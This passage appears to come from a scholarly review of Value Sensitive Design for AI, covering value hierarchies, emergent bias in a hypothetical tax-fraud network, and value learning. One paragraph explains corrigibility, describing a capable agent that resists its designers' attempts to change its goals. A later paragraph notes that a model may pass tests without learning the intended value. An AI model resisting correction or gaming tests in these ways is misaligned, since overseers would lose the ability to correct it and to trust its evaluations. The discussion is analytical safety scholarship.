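Another response is to give VSD more ethical content. Van Wynsberghe did this for care robots with four values from the ethics of care: attentiveness to the patient's needs, responsibility for meeting them, competence in doing so, and responsiveness, which means that the patient can guide the care. Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues (2021) start from this version in *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, and acknowledge the criticism that designers who draw values from stakeholders often cannot justify their trade-offs. The four values give designers something definite to look for, but Umbrello and colleagues do not rank them. The values can conflict even over whether a robot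 should ask permission, since responsiveness is a reason to ask and competence is a reason to proceed without asking.

Van Wynsberghe's version has also had little practical use. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) found no empirical study that had followed it. Landuyt's Delft engineering thesis, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (2026), tries to put it into practice but still describes it as a theoretical model without practical tools.

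Umbrello and colleagues come closer to a decision rule when they treat avoiding harm as a constraint on the design and doing good as a goal to pursue within it. The designers would then make the robot as capable as they could without exceeding the allowed risk. This would rule out some bad trade-offs, such as a faster robot that occasionally breaks a wrist. It would not tell the designers how much risk to allow, and they would have to allow some, because a robot that posed no risk could not lift anyone. A patient who stays in bed too long may also develop pressure sores, so the team would have to weigh one harm against another before it could say what the constraint forbids.

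## Learning systems and the chapter's place in AI safety research

A design team can write a limit on a care robot's grip force into its software, but after agreeing that the robot should respect its patient's dignity, the team still has to work out what to write. Umbrello and De Bellis say little about how to turn such a value into software. In a short section called "Harmonizing VSD", they expect designers to do it by combining VSD with the engineering practices of their own field.

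The team would first learn how developers currently build and test intelligent agents. It would then look for gaps in those practices and use conceptual and empirical investigations to fill them. Umbrello and De Bellis suggest starting with the values of safety, efficacy and proportionality, and they want developers' existing tests aligned with VSD's empirical methods. They expect this approach to appeal to engineers because VSD resembles the way engineers already work.

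This is sensible, but it does not tell an engineer what to change. A robotics company probably already checks that a robot's arm stops when it meets resistance. A VSD team might point out that some elderly patients have skin that tears easily, and the company would then have to test for a much lighter touch. Umbrello and De Bellis do not work through a case like this. Their most specific suggestion, oddly, is surveillance of AI designers to make "rogue design" less likely. That is a way of controlling developers, and it would affect their privacy, which a VSD team ought to consider too.

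Umbrello and De Bellis also say that nobody had yet applied VSD to intelligent agents. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an intelligent agent. They rely on a 2006 article by Mary Cummings for the resemblance between VSD and engineering. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) includes Cummings's work on missiles among 37 studies that applied VSD to AI. Umbrello and De Bellis count military robots as intelligent agents, so their own reference list may have included a precedent.

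### From a value to a requirement

Umbrello soon criticized the chapter himself. In the 2019 paper on the House of Lords evidence, he writes that VSD does not "provide a clear way of actually embedding values into a design" and that the chapter gave no "real account" of how the method could help when stakeholders conflict.

He addresses the first problem with the value hierarchy, a scheme by Ibo van de Poel of Delft University of Technology. The hierarchy places values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm says what people should do, or avoid doing, to realise a value in a particular setting. A design requirement is something engineers can build and check.

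Transparency, the value with the widest support in the Lords evidence, is one example. The main norm Umbrello found under it was that users and designers should be able to see a system's source code. He points out that the code alone does not explain why the system made one decision rather than another, or which data led to it. He therefore requires instead that the system continually explain the logic and inputs behind its decisions. A bank's loan software, for example, might have to state with every refusal which debts counted against the applicant.

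However, the translation of transparency into a design requirement goes wrong. Umbrello quotes Chris Reed, a law professor, who distinguishes between explaining how an AI decides before anyone uses it and finding out afterwards by testing it. Umbrello presents his requirement as a case of the former. But loan software that explains each refusal when it is made does not tell anyone in advance how it will treat the next applicant. A regulator who wanted Reed's advance explanation would not get it, even though the team could truthfully say it had designed for transparency. The hierarchy does at least require the team to write down each translation, so other people can spot mistakes like this one.

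Designers can also use the hierarchy from the bottom up, by starting with a requirement and asking which value it serves. Umbrello found diversity and inclusivity in the evidence only this way, because witnesses raised them as demands on data and design. He needs to work upward because so many AI systems are already in use, which in his view makes it "impotent" to consider values only in advance. This is a considerable retreat from the chapter, where the main point of VSD was to consider values before anything went wrong.

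He makes less progress on conflicts between stakeholders. For example, academics and companies may both favour transparency, but the companies may still refuse to publish their code. The 2019 paper credits the chapter with a means of settling moral overload, but also lists the difficulty of resolving it "in a clear and principled way" among VSD's limitations.

### A fraud detector that learns

Even a good requirement may not be enough if a system learns its behaviour from data. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, explain why with an imaginary tax office that wants software to pick out returns for officials to check for fraud. The office chooses a neural network, a program that learns from examples how much weight to give each piece of information, which might include the tax owed, the exemptions claimed, any earlier suspicion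 of fraud, and the taxpayer's age, sex and address. The network answers yes or no to whether a return should be checked. Its developers could train it to imitate experienced officials, or train it on which checked returns turned out to be fraudulent so that it learns to find more of them.

The office wants the network to be free from bias. In ordinary software, a VSD team could turn this value into a rule against using ethnicity, and also remove postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. Bias could still come from examples that represent some groups badly, or from prejudice in the officials whom the network imitates. Umbrello and van de Poel argue that even if the developers dealt with both, the network might behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody had written. They call such bias emergent, because nobody intended or foresaw it, and opaque, because someone inspecting the network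 might not see it. They warn that a learning system may in this way "disembody" the values its designers put into it.

Suppose the network learns to flag people who change address often and have several small employers. Nobody thought of removing either fact, but together they may pick out recent immigrants. The office then checks more immigrants and, partly for that reason, finds more fraud among them. When the developers retrain the network on the new cases, those cases seem to confirm the pattern.

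Removing ethnicity from the data can make this harder to detect. The office cannot compare how often the network flags different ethnic groups without knowing each person's ethnicity, so it may have to collect the information it wanted to avoid and keep it for audits.

Umbrello and van de Poel mention a partial remedy: training the network for fairness as well as for catching fraud. The developers would then need a numerical measure of fairness. They could require the network to flag the same share of every group, or to wrongly flag the same share of honest taxpayers in every group. If fraud rates differ between groups, a network that meets one of these standards will often fail the other. There is no technical reason to prefer either standard, so a team could usefully ask taxpayers and officials what they consider fair, though their answers might differ.

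### Three changes to the method

Umbrello and van de Poel propose to adapt VSD to AI in three ways. The first is to fill the middle level of the value hierarchy with seven principles of "AI for social good", which Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls and colleagues drew up. One of these, situational fairness, requires the tax office to remove variables and proxies that are irrelevant to fraud. Under another, it must set requirements that tests could show are unmet, and release the system in small steps. Others require explanations that suit the people who receive them. Umbrello and van de Poel accept that the principles will sometimes rule out a machine-learning technique.

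They also separate the values a design should promote from those it must respect, a distinction that Umbrello and other colleagues applied to care robots. They take the values to promote, such as good health, from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The values to respect include human autonomy, fairness, the prevention of harm and "explicability". A network that recovered a great deal of money for hospitals would still be unacceptable if it discriminated.

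Finally, they extend VSD over the whole life of a product, so that its makers keep monitoring it after release and redesign it if it develops unwanted effects. Of the three changes, this one does the most to address emergent bias, because no list of forbidden variables can cover a pattern the network hasn't learned yet. The tax office could compare its mistakes about different groups every month. But Umbrello and van de Poel do not say how large a difference should lead to a redesign, or who would have the authority to switch the system off in the meantime.

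Umbrello and van de Poel use the app Corona Datenspende as their worked example. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's disease-control agency, introduced it in April 2020. Users volunteered data such as heart rate, sleep and physical activity, which the institute used to map possible infections by postcode. Umbrello and van de Poel derive norms of privacy and fairness from the prevention of harm. Engineers can address some privacy concerns with pseudonyms, storage on the user's phone and automatic deletion after a set time.

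Other harms depend on how people behave. Employers might make a voluntary app compulsory. People might switch their phones off to hide whom they had met, or feel safe and keep less distance from others. Umbrello and van de Poel recommend trials that grow gradually, as with a new drug, and they think the institute may have been unwise to release the app directly. The advice is good, but some of these worries apply to contact-tracing apps, and Datenspende, as they describe it, did not record whom its users had met. They also applied their method after the app had been built, so the example illustrates the method but does not test it.

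### What happens in technical investigations

In a 2023 review of almost three decades of work on VSD, Anne Gerdes and Tove Faber Frandsen examined how researchers had carried out technical investigations. According to van de Wal and colleagues, the review found that practice varies widely and needs further development. Cociancig and Heuer cite it for the stronger claim that VSD researchers often neglect technical investigations.

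Cociancig and Heuer could not confirm that neglect in work on AI. They began with 474 studies and kept the 37 in which researchers carried out at least one of VSD's investigations on an AI system. Of these, 21 included all three kinds. Most technical investigations involved translating values into requirements, but researchers seldom explained how they had done it, and in one study they conceded that "usually more than one translation is possible". Cociancig and Heuer recommend that teams check their translations by comparing them with existing systems or by showing mock-ups to designers.

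Only one of the 37 studies reported repeating an investigation. Other teams may have done so without mentioning it, but the number is still surprisingly low for a method whose supporters, including Umbrello and De Bellis, rely on repetition to correct its mistakes. The studies also used VSD in much the same way regardless of the kind of AI. Cociancig and Heuer left out studies that altered VSD, so their results can't be used to judge whether changes like those of 2021 help.

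### Values that a machine learns

Umbrello and De Bellis ask whose values an agent should serve and how designers can find out what these are, whereas Nate Soares, in his contribution to Yampolskiy's volume, asks how a machine could learn values at all. His system would have to learn from few labelled examples and work out what a label refers to in the world.

The second difficulty is easy to underestimate. Suppose a care robot's developers label recordings of patients as "comfortable" or "uncomfortable". Comfortable patients tend to lie still and make little noise, but so do heavily sedated ones. If the recordings include no sedated patients, the robot may learn to classify anyone who is still and quiet as comfortable. Designers could learn what patients mean by comfort by interviewing them for months, but that alone wouldn't correct the robot's error.

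Umbrello and De Bellis cite Soares's paper when they warn against giving an agent a finite set of rules, but they do not discuss his alternative, which is to have the agent learn from labeled examples. The two proposals would work quite well together. Somebody has to label the examples, and VSD can help designers choose who does it and notice whose comfort the recordings leave out. A learning method could then extend the labels to situations that no interview had covered, though it might make mistakes.

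They also cite a paper by Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong on corrigibility, which means roughly that a system lets its operators correct it or switch it off. The paper is one of several cited after a remark that agents should interact with users in an expected and ethical manner. Corrigibility deserved more attention, because VSD relies on it. Umbrello and De Bellis say that if something goes wrong, designers can fix it in "future iterations". They can do this with a care robot, but an agent capable enough to understand that its designers meant to change its goals might have a reason to stop them, since the change would make it less likely to achieve its present goals. Redesign would then fail when it mattered most. In 2019 Umbrello avoids this difficulty by largely setting superintelligence aside and arguing only about existing and near-future systems.

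Developers now try to train values into AI models. Anthropic, for example, has published a constitution for its model Claude that sets out how the model should act and why. A VSD team could help write such a document, and the team would then need the arguments from its conceptual investigation as well as its final list of requirements.

Writing a value down does not ensure that a model learns it. A model trained on cases that closely resemble a test might pass the test without having learned the value behind it. The team would therefore also have to test the model in situations unlike those in its training, and even then they could not be sure how the model would act elsewhere.

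### Reception and influence

Häggström predicted in 2018 that Yampolskiy's volume would become essential reading, but he did not single out Umbrello and De Bellis among its contributors. He referred readers to Michaël Trazzi's chapter-by-chapter review for a fuller account. Trazzi found Umbrello and De Bellis's chapter "too abstract" and wanted either more concrete applications or a more precise formalisation, but he found Soares's chapter clear and concrete.

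The request for applications was fair, since Umbrello and De Bellis never develop a value into something an engineer could build. A formalisation would have helped less, because although one can state a learning problem in mathematics, it is hard to see what a formula would add to advice about whom to interview.

The chapter's influence seems to have been small and is clearest in Umbrello's own later work. In 2019, Umbrello used it as a source for values relevant to AI, such as safety and accountability, and as the starting point for the study of the Lords evidence. In 2021, Umbrello and van de Poel listed intelligent agents among the technologies to which researchers had tentatively applied VSD, and remarked that such studies do not account for the particular problems of AI. In *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* (2022), Umbrello and Yampolskiy, the volume's editor, use VSD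 to consider a narrower subject, how the makers of self-driving cars could let people understand and check the cars' decisions.
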